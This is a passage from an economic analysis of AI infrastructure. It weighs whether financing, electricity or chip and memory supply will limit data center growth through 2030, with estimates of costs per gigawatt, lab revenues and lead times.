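If Anthropic stopped paying, the losses would fall in this order:

1. Broadcom could take over the lease itself or arrange a sale of the racks.
2. Money from a sale would go first to the A1 and A2 lenders.
3. Broadcom would cover what these lenders were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.
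4. The B lenders would receive whatever was left.

The B lenders charge 2.75 points more than the A2 lenders, both because Broadcom doesn't protect them and because they are repaid last. Broadcom's support therefore saves at most about $800 million a year in interest on the $30 billion it covers.

The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT load. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders still charge 7.75 percent interest at the Lake Mariner site, probably because construction could run late. The buildings require about $11 billion of debt per gigawatt and the chips up to $34.5 billion, so the total is close to Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $44 billion.

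Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Lenders committed much of this money before Anthropic's revenue rose above $47 billion in May 2026. If the lease payments cover the TPU debt in equal parts over five years, Anthropic would owe about $9 billion in the first year, including interest. That equals a year of its revenue when it announced the plan, but only a fifth of its revenue by May.

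This case is weaker evidence that much larger borrowing is possible. Investors took the risk of an Anthropic default without a supplier's support on only 13 percent of the TPU debt. Broadcom and two large investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 GW in the same way through 2028. On the same terms per gigawatt, Broadcom's maximum exposure would approach $580 billion, minus whatever the labs had already repaid. Lenders would then have to judge whether Broadcom could pay, and any slump that made the labs default would also hurt Broadcom's own business. Anthropic's revenue also grew fivefold in about five months, which few other borrowers could expect to match.

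### How much must a gigawatt earn?

A data center pays for itself only if its yearly revenue covers the wear on the equipment, the return that investors expect and the running costs. A simple version of this revenue test is:

**R = S ÷ 6 + B ÷ 20 + r × (S + B) + E**

R is the revenue needed in the first year. S is the cost of the servers, which Alphabet writes off over six years. B is the cost of the building and its electrical and cooling equipment, which Alphabet writes off over 7 to 40 years, so 20 is a middle value. The cost of capital, r, is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and E is the electricity bill.

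For one gigawatt of Vera Rubin at Nvidia's August prices, S is $40 billion and B is $20 billion. Lenders in the Anthropic deals charged between roughly 5 and 8.5 percent, and shareholders expect more, so 10 percent is a reasonable value for r. With electricity at $1.3 billion, the gigawatt has to earn:

- $6.7 billion for wear on the servers
- $1.0 billion for wear on the building
- $6.0 billion for investors
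- $1.3 billion for electricity

The total is $15.0 billion a year. The test slightly overstates the cost in later years, because investors earn their return on a balance that shrinks as the owner repays them. Equal annual payments, like those on a mortgage, would lower the figure to $12.8 billion. Neither figure includes staff, repairs or research.

The result depends most on how long the chips stay useful and what they cost:

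| Assumption | Revenue needed per GW, first year |
|---|---|
| $60 billion, six-year chips, 10% return | $15.0 billion |
| Same, with a 6% return | $12.6 billion |
| Same, with three-year chips and a 10% return | $21.6 billion |
| $100 billion, three quarters of it for servers | $25.1 billion |

Current market rents easily pass this test. At $2.74 an hour per chip, a gigawatt of older H100s would bring in $16.6 billion a year if customers rented all of them. Nick Robbins, a vice president at CoreWeave, says even Nvidia's much older A100 and V100 still earn strong returns. He has an interest in saying so, because longer-lived chips make CoreWeave's borrowing look safer, but current rents support his claim. Rents would fall quickly if the computing shortage ended.

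The labs bear the cost through rent and have to recover it from people who use AI. Epoch AI gives annualized revenue of over $47 billion for Anthropic in May 2026 and over $25 billion for OpenAI in February. Their combined $72 billion would support about 5 GW at $15 billion per gigawatt a year. The two labs should have 10 to 11 GW by the end of 2026, which would require roughly $160 billion a year. If their revenue grew fivefold a year, as Li and Bye found for the leading developers, it would reach that level about six months after these dates. The labs would also have to pay staff, and investors cover the shortfall while revenue catches up.

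For 2027, the discounted plans of 12 to 24 GW would need $180 billion to $360 billion of additional revenue a year. TrendForce's forecast of $1.5 trillion of capex implies a similar amount. If the nine companies divide their capex as Alphabet does, with 65 percent for servers and network equipment, depreciation would be $189 billion a year and the return on capital $150 billion. The total of $339 billion, before electricity, is 4.7 times the two labs' annualized revenue in the spring. Another year of fivefold growth would add almost $290 billion to that revenue, but doubling would add only $72 billion.

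Other customers will pay part of the bill. Amazon, Microsoft and Google brought in $110 billion from their cloud businesses in the third quarter, about $39 billion more than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. This increase includes ordinary cloud computing and the rent that labs pay, so it can't simply be added to the labs' revenue. Some companies also make money by using AI in their own products, as Meta does when it uses AI to choose ads.

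### AI spending as a share of the economy

TrendForce forecasts that nine cloud companies will spend close to $1 trillion in 2026. That is 0.8 percent of world output, which is roughly $123 trillion a year, and 3 percent of American output, which is about $32 trillion. About half of the spending takes place in the United States, so spending there is nearer 1.5 percent of American output.

If AI spending grew 70 percent a year until 2030, the pace that Colette Kress expected Nvidia's supply to allow in its next fiscal year, and economies grew 5 percent a year including inflation, the shares would be:

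| Year | AI spending | Share of world output | Compared with US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% | 3% |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 1.3% | 5% |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 2.1% | 8% |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | 3.5% | 13% |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | 5.6% | 21% |

American telecom companies' capital spending peaked at roughly 1.2 percent of US output in 2000. The Federal Reserve thinks the AI buildout may soon overtake the pace of that boom. This fits with AI spending of about 1.5 percent of US output if the Fed measures telecom investment more broadly than the 1.2 percent figure does. Britain put about 7 percent of its national income into railways in 1847, at the height of the Railway Mania. The 2030 figure for the whole world would be close to that, and Britain could draw on capital from abroad, which the world as a whole can't do.

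Investment of every kind takes about a quarter of world output. AI would need more than a fifth of that investment by 2030, leaving less for housing, factories and roads unless people saved much more. A company that stops replacing its AI chips has little left after about six years, whereas railways and cables last for decades.

Seventy percent growth through 2030 is therefore very unlikely unless AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth. Goldman Sachs expects AI capex to rise from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031, growth of 16 percent a year. That would keep AI spending at roughly 1 percent of world output.

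### Is capital already the bottleneck?

*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article on The Information, takes the opposite view to Epoch AI. It cites Jensen Huang's figure of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and McKinsey's projection that data center demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, and estimates that total investment could approach $7 trillion. The article is based on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three smaller cloud companies that depend on borrowed money.

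The executives were less sure than the title implies. Robbins said that the markets would always finance contracts with investment-grade customers. Charles Fisher, Lambda's chief financial officer, called the mismatch "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because customers want chips sooner than anyone can build data centers. Their examples suggest that money is scarce mainly for companies without a strong tenant or guarantor. Nebius has such backing and borrows against Meta's promise to buy any computing that Nebius doesn't sell to others.

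Matt Brill, who leads investment in North American investment-grade bonds at the asset manager Invesco, makes the broader argument that credit may determine the pace of the AI revolution (Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*). His firm gains when borrowers pay higher rates, but he is among the people who decide whether to lend.

Lenders charged AI companies more in the autumn but also lent them more. In October investors sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily because of its growing debt, and the cost of insuring against a default by Meta or Oracle rose sharply. Some data center developers paid up to 7.2 percent on investment-grade bonds. Yet four companies raised $50 billion and another €15 billion between October 29 and November 5, according to Moltzen. AI debt issued in November had reached $80 billion by the 29th, already the second-highest monthly total of the year after June's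 $115 billion.

Capital costs more partly because interest rates have risen generally. Yields on some US Treasury bonds reached their highest level since 2002, partly because governments are also borrowing heavily. In October, Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, urged central banks to stay cautious and lean toward higher rates because inflation was persistent. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi, thinks AI investment is itself adding to the cost of capital by raising the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

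Higher interest rates alone would not stop the build-out. For a gigawatt of data center capacity that costs $60 billion to build, one extra percentage point adds $0.6 billion a year, or 4 percent of the revenue it needs. Shortening the life of the chips from six years to three adds 11 times as much. Lenders worried about shorter chip lives may refuse to lend at any rate, so credit could shrink abruptly even if interest rates have risen only gradually.

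Microsoft is the clearest counterexample to a general shortage of capital. It spent about $45 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had planned, because other companies delivered data centers late. It had the cash, and its free cash flow remained positive.

### The case that investors are overbuilding

When money is cheap and plentiful, investors and lenders can also finance more data centers than customers need. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) defines a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash flows can't justify. It measures this as the logarithm of the market price minus the logarithm of an estimated fundamental value. A large gap alone is weak evidence of a bubble, because the estimate may leave out growth that investors rightly expect. The gap is more worrying if it persists and widens while prices rise at an increasing rate and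 sales remain weak.

In May 2026 Wang and Chen concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with local bubbles. They placed the bubbles among highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects. The largest chip and cloud companies had revenue and profits to support much of their value. Wang and Chen wrote that a credit-driven bubble, in which borrowing inflates prices and then collapses, would become relevant if AI spending relied heavily on debt or circular financing. This year's borrowing meets much of that condition.

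Central banks have also become more worried. In September and October the Federal Reserve asked 23 contacts at banks, investment funds and advisory firms about risks to the financial system, and 87 percent named AI, up from 50 percent in the survey it published in May. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, utilities and the funds that lend to them. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said that opaque financing "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* warns of risks beyond stock prices, possibly including lasting structural changes.

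Evidence from late 2026 doesn't yet show overbuilding, since old chips still rent for high prices and cloud revenue is growing by 39 to 103 percent a year. But the argument that companies are overbuilding concerns capacity that will open in 2028 or later, and they have already signed contracts for much of it. If demand fell by then, they would still have to pay for leases and orders they made at the top of the market.

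### How many gigawatts would the money buy?

A rough ceiling for 2027 starts with the four largest companies' operating cash flow of $700 billion, which would reach about $910 billion if it grew 30 percent, in line with the EBITDA forecast. AI-related debt is on course to reach about $650 billion in 2026. As in the discounted plans, 10 to 20 percent of the money goes to warehouses, offices and ordinary servers, and a gigawatt costs $60 billion to $100 billion.

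| AI-related debt in 2027 | Total money | New capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Half of 2026 | $1.24 trillion | 10–19 GW |
| Same as 2026 | $1.56 trillion | 12–23 GW |
| Twice 2026 | $2.21 trillion | 18–33 GW |

If lenders lend only as much as they did in 2026, the money would pay for almost exactly the 12 to 24 GW that remains of the 2027 plans after discounting. The table leaves out cash from Oracle, the Chinese companies and smaller builders, as well as new share sales. It also leaves out dividends, share buybacks and the repayment of old debt, which use up cash and so partly offset the missing sources.

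If debt stayed at the 2026 level and cash flow grew 30 percent a year through 2030, the companies would have about $8.2 trillion over four years, enough for 66 to 123 GW. More than two thirds of that would come from their own earnings. But the companies expect much of their earnings growth to come from AI, so if AI revenue fell short, their cash flow would shrink just as lenders became less willing to fill the gap.

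## Which limit binds first?

In 2027, the available money would pay for about as many gigawatts as companies plan to add, and the American power supply could support a similar number. Whether money or power runs out first depends mainly on the price of a gigawatt, which scarce chips are pushing up.

### Plans and ceilings by year

The table compares the discounted plans with the three ceilings, in gigawatts of IT load added worldwide each year. The ceilings cover different places and periods, so comparing them requires extra assumptions, which the last column lists.

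| GW added in the year | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted plans | 12–24 | 15–31 | 22–43 | cloud companies raise spending 20% a year after 2027 |
| Chip ceiling | 24–30 | 33–44 | 48–100 | AI wafers grow 20–36% in 2028; for 2030, 20% a year at the low end and half of all EUV capacity at the high end |
| Power ceiling | 17–22 | 18–28 | 18–36 | US ceiling divided by a US share of 50–64%; up to 15 GW of grid connections in 2030 |
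| Money ceiling | 12–23 | 15–27 | 21–40 | cash flow grows 30% a year, debt stays at the 2026 level |
| **Gap at $60 billion per GW** | **2–7** | **4–13** | **7–25** | plans minus the lowest ceiling |
| **Gap at $100 billion per GW** | **0** | **0** | **1–4** | plans minus the lowest ceiling |

The power row gives the world total at which American sites would run out of power. Companies could exceed it by building more abroad.

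When the price of a gigawatt rises, the gigawatts planned and the gigawatts that available money can buy both fall, because each is a dollar amount divided by that price. At $60 billion per gigawatt, the plans for 2027 come to 24 GW and there is money for 23 GW, but power for only 17 to 22 GW, so power is the limit. At $100 billion, plans and money both fall to about 12 GW, and some power would go unused. The limit switches from power to money at a price between $60 billion and $78 billion. Jensen Huang's figure in August 2026 was $60 billion, and he had already spoken of $80 billion to $100 billion "soon".

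If the cloud companies kept their spending flat after 2027, the plans would stay at 13 to 26 GW a year. The gap at $60 billion would then be at most 8 GW in both 2028 and 2030.

Chips are never the lowest limit in the table, although buyers complain about them more than anything else. The chip row counts processor wafers but not memory, which may be scarcer. A chip shortage that raises prices also lowers the figures in the plans and money rows, so those figures already reflect part of the shortage.

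### Fifty gigawatts and $1.5 trillion

The SemiAnalysis forecast of 50 GW of new data centers in 2027 is far above every row for that year. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the low end of Huang's 2025 range, 50 GW would cost $2.5 trillion. TrendForce expects the nine largest cloud companies to spend just over $1.5 trillion. Several differences in what the two numbers cover explain most of the $1 trillion gap.

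Some of the 50 GW is not for AI. In its 2024 study of how far AI training could scale, Epoch AI expected non-AI data centers in the United States to grow from about 37 GW to 60 GW by 2030, or nearly 4 GW a year. If the rest of the world adds as much non-AI capacity, about 42 GW of the 50 GW is for AI.

Companies other than the nine also build data centers. Dell'Oro, a market research firm, forecast in June that worldwide data center capex would pass $1 trillion in 2026 (IEEE ComSoc, *Dell'Oro*, 2026). A month earlier, TrendForce (2026) had forecast that the nine companies would spend $830 billion. Together, these forecasts imply that all other companies will spend at least $170 billion in 2026, about a fifth as much as the nine. At the same ratio, they would spend $300 billion in 2027.

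Leasing also lowers a cloud company's capex, because the landlord pays for construction and the tenant's capex includes only the servers. If cloud companies lease half of the 42 GW, and buildings cost $14 billion a gigawatt, as Epoch AI estimated, landlords would pay about $300 billion.

| AI capacity in 2027 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost of 42 GW at $50 billion each | 2,100 |
| Nine cloud companies, without warehouses, offices and ordinary servers | 1,200–1,350 |
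| Other builders | 300 |
| Landlords | 300 |
| **Not covered** | **150–300** |

If servers cost $36 billion a gigawatt, the uncovered amount equals 4 to 8 GW of finished halls without chips. At Huang's newer price of $60 billion a gigawatt, it would be 11 to 15 GW. Dell'Oro may already count some landlords among the other builders, in which case more halls would stand empty.

As a second check, dividing TrendForce's forecast of $920 billion in AI server revenue by Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt gives 31 GW. Using Nvidia's figure of $40 billion for Vera Rubin gives 23 GW. This range is close to the wafer estimate of 24 to 30 GW, which is based on factory output rather than sales forecasts.

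The 50 GW figure is therefore believable for buildings but not for AI capacity in use. Even with the cheaper servers, about 11 GW of AI halls would still lack chips at the end of 2027, though they could house chips that arrive in 2028.

### The bottleneck that keeps moving

Nvidia's H100 was in short supply in 2023, mostly because of limited packaging capacity. TSMC could process only 14,000 to 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month in December 2023. In the blog post *The AI Bullwhip*, venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) writes that renting an H100 on demand cost more than $9 an hour after ChatGPT's launch. Tunguz argues that shortages have since moved on to memory and flash storage, server processors, hard disks and finally the data centers themselves, with a lag of years and a higher base cost each time.

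Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that power would probably bind first, followed by chip production, and reached a similar view in its April 2025 study of AI supercomputers. In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by Chiam and colleagues, stated that the industry had moved past shortages of packaging and power into a shortage of silicon. That month, Wallstreetcn's *The computing power bottleneck has shifted from CoWoS to EUV* reported that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had compared the changing bottleneck to a game of whack-a-mole.

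By summer, sources were naming more limits. Chuang (2026), in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck*, named memory as the bottleneck. Five days earlier, Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, had argued that land, power and local consent might now matter as much as chips. Both wrote for DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade news service. In June, C.C. Wei of TSMC had listed power, chip capacity, equipment and suppliers, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," he said, as quoted by Wang (2026) in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*.

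| Date | Limit named | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | packaging | TSMC's capacity rose almost fivefold in two years |
| 2024 | power, then packaging and HBM | AI power grew faster than Epoch AI expected |
| April 2025 | power for the largest single site | record site power kept doubling every 10 months |
| March 2026 | N3 wafers and memory | memory prices soared, and TSMC announced another N3 factory |
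| July 2026 | memory, or land and power | both shortages continued |

The 2023 packaging shortage eased because TSMC could add lines quickly. Wafer factories take longer to build and gas turbines take longer to deliver, so the shortages reported in 2026 will probably last longer.

### Which forecasts held?

Epoch AI's 2024 study made numerical forecasts that can be checked against 2026 data. The amount of computing used for the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year. If that trend continued to 2030, the largest run would use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 5,000 times as many as the run behind Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW. Power needs grow more slowly, because better chips, lower numerical precision and longer runs should together cut the power for a given amount of training 24-fold. The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

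Epoch AI then estimated what each input could support and found that power was the tightest limit. A single campus might have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, slightly less than a training run on trend would need. A developer that spread training over many sites might have 2 to 45 GW. Chip factories would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations in the median case, more than four times the trend. Training data and communication delays would probably allow runs at least that large.

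| Epoch AI's forecast in 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| TSMC packages 33,000–35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, then 60% more each year | about 37,000, then 70,000 at the end of 2025, well above the 55,000 that 60% growth implies |
| AI data centers in North America grow from 3 GW in 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, so about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025 | chips running worldwide needed about 15 GW, perhaps 11 GW of it in the US |
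| all US data centers reach 90 GW in 2030 | BloombergNEF now expects 118 GW |
| about 20% of advanced wafers go to AI chips | about 10% in 2025, but nearly 60% of N3 in 2026 |
| gas plants take less than two years to build | buyers wait five to seven years for large turbines |

Forecasts of supply were mostly too low, for both power and packaging. The exception was gas plants, where Epoch AI was too optimistic because it counted construction time but did not foresee the queue for turbines. It correctly predicted that HBM would stay scarce. It expected enough processor wafers because AI chips were still a small part of TSMC's output. It mentioned only as a possibility that AI chips would take over TSMC's newest process, which began to happen two years later.

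The 2025 study covered single supercomputers. It projected that the largest one in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI thought that the industry could find the chips and the money, but that 9 GW was beyond any existing industrial site.

The cost forecast has already proved too low. It implies $22 billion per gigawatt, but Nvidia's part alone now costs about $40 billion per gigawatt with Vera Rubin. The power forecast can't be judged before 2030, but OpenAI's planned Ohio campus would exceed 9 GW, and the power capacity of the largest site is growing faster than the yearly doubling that Epoch AI had measured.

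### Why growth rates can't identify the limit

A teaching calculator hosted by Stanford compares growth rates and treats the slowest-growing input as the bottleneck. Its default rates are 45 percent a year for chip production, 35 percent for network links, 28 percent for memory bandwidth and 15 percent for energy capacity, against 310 percent for demand. The calculator therefore identifies energy as the bottleneck, but its makers call it a toy and warn that the inputs depend on one another.

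These rates use different units, though. Chip production is measured in operations per second and power in gigawatts, and a gigawatt supports about 40 percent more computing each year. Fifteen percent more power therefore supports about 61 percent more computing, which is faster growth than in chip production. The 28 percent for memory bandwidth is the improvement from one chip generation to the next, not the growth in memory production.

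Growth rates also leave out how much of each input is spare today. Suppose supply is s times the present need and grows by a factor g each year, while demand grows by a factor D. The input runs out after this many years:

**t = ln( s ) ÷ ln( D ÷ g )**

With the calculator's demand growth, D is 4.1, meaning that demand multiplies by 4.1 each year. A grid that starts with ten times the power AI needs and grows 15 percent a year would meet that demand for 1.8 years. Chip factories that start with 20 percent more capacity than AI needs and grow 45 percent a year would meet it for two months. These amounts of spare capacity are invented, but they show that chip factories can run out before the grid does, even when their capacity grows three times as fast.

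### Prices and idle equipment

Buyers bid up the price of a binding input, and the other inputs sit idle until it arrives. Each limit should therefore leave different traces:

| Limit | What it should cause | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | high rents for old chips, rising memory prices, finished halls without servers | the first two are clear; halls may wait for servers in 2027 |
| Power | chips in storage, owners replacing old chips to reuse their power, rising prices for power capacity | capacity prices at PJM's cap; little sign of the rest |
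| Money | canceled orders, falling chip rents, credit only for the strongest borrowers | dearer credit, but record borrowing and high rents |

Memory prices are the strongest signal of which limit binds first. In March, Patel estimated that memory would make up 30 percent of the big technology companies' 2026 capital spending, according to Wallstreetcn. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put the share at 47 percent for 2026 and 68 percent for 2027, counting both working memory and flash storage. That forecast's growth rates imply that the cloud companies would spend about $430 billion on memory in 2026 and $940 billion in 2027, while their other capital spending would fall by nearly a tenth.

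The 68 percent is probably too high. Gartner (2026) forecast in August that memory makers' worldwide revenue would be $837 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. If the 2027 total is only slightly above $1 trillion, the nine companies would buy about nine tenths of the world's memory by value, leaving about a tenth for phones, computers and everyone else's servers. But the two firms agree on the direction, and both totals are large enough that AI companies have to account for them in their budgets.

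Some of the rise in prices may be temporary. The title of Tunguz's post refers to the bullwhip effect, in which a modest rise in final demand leads to much larger orders further up the supply chain because each buyer adds a safety margin. A Dell'Oro analyst thought some buyers had bought early to avoid price increases. Large orders can also include some hardware that customers will never take. EconoTimes reports that Dell had $95 billion of unfilled AI server orders at the end of July 2026, almost six times what it sold that quarter. Either a chip shortage or customers waiting for buildings would produce such a backlog.

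Wafer prices are a poorer guide to the N3 shortage, because TSMC rations its output instead of charging as much as customers would pay. Its gross margin fell 1.3 points to 66.4 percent in the third quarter, according to 张's report of the October earnings call, even though customers wanted more than it could make. The shortage shows up in how long customers wait and how few extra wafers they get.

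If power were scarce and Blackwells easy to buy, owners would be replacing their H100s to free up grid connections. A gigawatt of H100s earns about $16.6 billion a year at the October rental price, and a gigawatt of Blackwells would earn $40 billion at the November price. The swap costs about $25 billion for Nvidia's hardware, so it would pay for itself in a little over a year. H100s are still renting well, which suggests that new chips are scarcer than power. This result depends on rental prices that large customers don't pay. At half the Blackwell rent, the swap would take about seven years to pay off, and owners would have no reason to make it.

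The cost of gas plants points the other way. In 2024 Epoch AI used about $900 per kilowatt for a plant without carbon capture. SemiAnalysis's 2026 valuation of large plants works out to about $2,600. The figures may not include the same items, but accounting differences probably explain only a small part of the nearly threefold rise. PJM's capacity price is no longer a useful measure of the region's shortage because it is at its legal cap and can't rise further.

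### The case for power

Paying more can do little to increase the supply of power before 2030, unlike the supply of chips or capital. A company can outbid a phone maker for wafers or offer lenders a better rate, but it can't get a new turbine or transmission line in a year or two at any price. In the table, the power ceiling barely rises between 2027 and 2028, while the chip and capital ceilings rise quickly. By 2030, power is the lowest ceiling in most combinations with a price near $60 billion per gigawatt.

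Local opposition adds to the delay. Hsiao cites Digital Gateway, a large data center project in Virginia that its developer, Blackstone-owned QTS, canceled in 2026. In *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, Liu (2026) reports that research firms at an October conference described power, construction speed, immature technology and funding as hurdles.

The best evidence against this case is the 40 campuses that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues pictured. Together they would add more than 24 GW in 2027, which exceeds the power ceiling for that year. Several of the largest, such as Crusoe's in Texas and Amazon's in Indiana, already run frontier models. Unless many of the 40 lack firm power, the ceiling based on BloombergNEF's record year is too low, probably by several gigawatts.

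### The case for chips

Current evidence of a shortage is clearest for chips. Nvidia can't promise all the growth its customers want, and in March Chiam and colleagues contacted every small cloud company they knew and found no AI chip clusters available to rent.

TSMC's October earnings call provides unusual support for the view that chip factories bind first, because the company also checked the other limits. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC reviews its customers' capital spending, finances, data center construction and power supply when it plans capacity, and has sent teams to the United States to inspect the sites. After taking these into account, TSMC still found that demand exceeded supply, and it expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026.

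TSMC had reason to sound confident because it spoke on a day when Asian chip stocks were falling on fears about AI spending. But it also has reason to be careful, since it bears the cost of any factory that customers don't fill. Its capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year. Even if it puts most new capacity into advanced processes, it will struggle to match the 1.8-fold yearly growth in the power that AI chips need.

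This case weakens over time because new N3 factories will raise the limit on chip supply well above the plans, though memory could remain scarce for longer.

### The case for money

Capital is the tightest limit in 2027 and 2028 if a gigawatt costs $80 billion or more. Any further increase in spending has to come from lenders, shareholders or faster growth in earnings. Funding can also fall faster than chip production, because lenders can stop buying AI bonds within weeks while existing factories continue to produce wafers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic, expect interest rates to rise sharply as the build-out competes for capital.

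Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the supply of money. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected eight cloud companies to spend more than $520 billion in 2026, 24 percent more than the year before. It later raised its growth forecast for 2026 to 61 percent, then to 79 percent in May 2026, 98 percent in August and 106 percent in October. The October forecast put total spending at $957 billion for nine companies, and the addition of ByteDance explains only part of the increase. TrendForce has also raised its total for 2027 from about $1.3 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion. If capital had been limiting spending, forecasts would have fallen or companies would have missed them for lack of funds.

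Much of the extra money went to higher prices, though. If memory takes 47 percent of $957 billion, about $507 billion remains for everything else, slightly less than the entire budget that TrendForce expected a year earlier. In May, TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion to more expensive components. Investors have been willing to pay higher prices during a shortage, but that doesn't show they would pay for twice as many gigawatts.

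### How one shortage causes another

A memory shortage raises the price of a gigawatt, so the same capital buys fewer gigawatts. If memory rose from 47 to 68 percent of the cost and other prices stayed the same, a $60 billion gigawatt would cost about $99 billion. At 58 percent, which fits Gartner's revenue forecast better, it would cost $76 billion. Either increase could make capital, rather than power, the binding limit in 2027, even though the original shortage is in memory factories.

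Higher interest rates raise the cost of power projects more than that of chips, because power plants take much longer to pay off. With equal yearly payments, a rise from 7 to 9 percent adds 16 percent to the annual cost of a plant financed over 20 years, but only 6 percent to that of servers financed over six. Solar farms and batteries are especially sensitive to rates because they use no fuel, so nearly all their cost is capital. A credit squeeze in 2027 could therefore delay plants that data centers will need in 2029 or 2030, after the squeeze has passed.

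A late power connection also makes a chip shortage worse, because it leaves scarce chips idle. A gigawatt of Blackwell chips left without power for a month loses about $3.4 billion in rent at November's prices. That is as much as the lowest cost estimate for the on-site gas generators needed to run them, so a developer who expects a delay of more than a month or two has good reason to buy generators, if any are for sale. Developers who do so join the same queue for turbines and engines as the utilities, which lengthens the wait for grid power for later data centers.

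## What would a shortfall do to the pace of AI scaling?

If supply fell short of plans by up to 7 GW in 2027 and 25 GW in 2030, the world's stock of AI chips would grow more slowly. The frontier labs would be affected later than other users, because they use only part of that stock and can pay to take over more of it.

### How long can the labs outgrow the world?

OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, openly available models and the systems that choose ads and posts. Epoch AI's example from May 2026 starts the two labs at 20 percent and lets them quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples. Their share after t years is then:

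**20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t**

The labs' share of the world's compute doubles in about two and a half years, passes 80 percent in five, and would reach 100 percent after about five and a half. The labs' compute could then grow no faster than the world's total. The five largest labs start with a higher share, 6.1 million of roughly 16 million H100e, so at the same rates they would reach 100 percent in a little over three years, in 2029.

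Company plans suggest a similar result. The table starts from about 15 GW of AI chips running worldwide, then adds what chip factories could supply in 2026 and the discounted plans for 2027. The labs' figures are their own forecasts or outside estimates, including OpenAI's guess that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025.

| End of year | AI capacity worldwide | OpenAI and Anthropic | Their share |
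|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 GW | 3.3 GW | 22% |
| 2026 | 32–37 GW | 10.5 GW | 28–33% |
| 2027 | 44–61 GW | 21.5 GW | 35–49% |

In a shortage, the labs would run out of room to grow sooner. To meet these figures they need 11 GW of new capacity in 2027, which is a little under half of the 24 GW the world would add in a good year but more than 90 percent of the 12 GW it would add in a bad one. Other companies hold long contracts for much of the new capacity, so the labs would have to buy some of them out, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium for it. Smaller developers, which can't pay such prices, would lose access to computing first.

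Once no spare capacity remains, quadrupling AI compute every year would require the whole industry to quadruple its output every year. Chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective a year, so spending would have to roughly triple each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or 7 percent of world output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

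### Lead times and cautious investors

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that growth would slow even without a hard ceiling. Their lead time runs from planning a new AI model to releasing it. It gets longer as the investment grows, because the developer has to wait for bigger things:

| What the lab has to do | Investment | Lead time |
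|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Fitting a line through these estimates gives roughly one extra year for every tenfold increase in investment. (Near the end of the article, Edelman and Ho mention 8 months instead, and say 4 is plausible.)

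Lead times would not matter much if investors were willing to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They aren't, because nobody knows what the returns will be, and a mistake at that scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Edelman and Ho expect them to go in steps, putting in perhaps ten times as much as before, waiting for the product to reach customers and then deciding again. If every round is ten times as large as the last and takes L years, spending grows by a factor of:

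**10^(1 ÷ L) a year**

If each tenfold step in scale takes one lead time, annual growth is 3.2-fold with a two-year lead time, 2.2-fold with three years and 1.6-fold with five. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing capacity, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they put it around 2035. One extra year per tenfold step would account for less than two years of that delay. The rest accumulates because investors are assumed to wait for each longer round to finish before starting the next, so the five-year delay depends heavily on that assumption.

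So far, AI companies have not waited long for revenue from one round of investment before starting the next. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and lenders committed most of the money for Anthropic's $50 billion project before Anthropic's revenue could have paid for it. When rounds overlap like this, growth can stay fast even if each round takes years.

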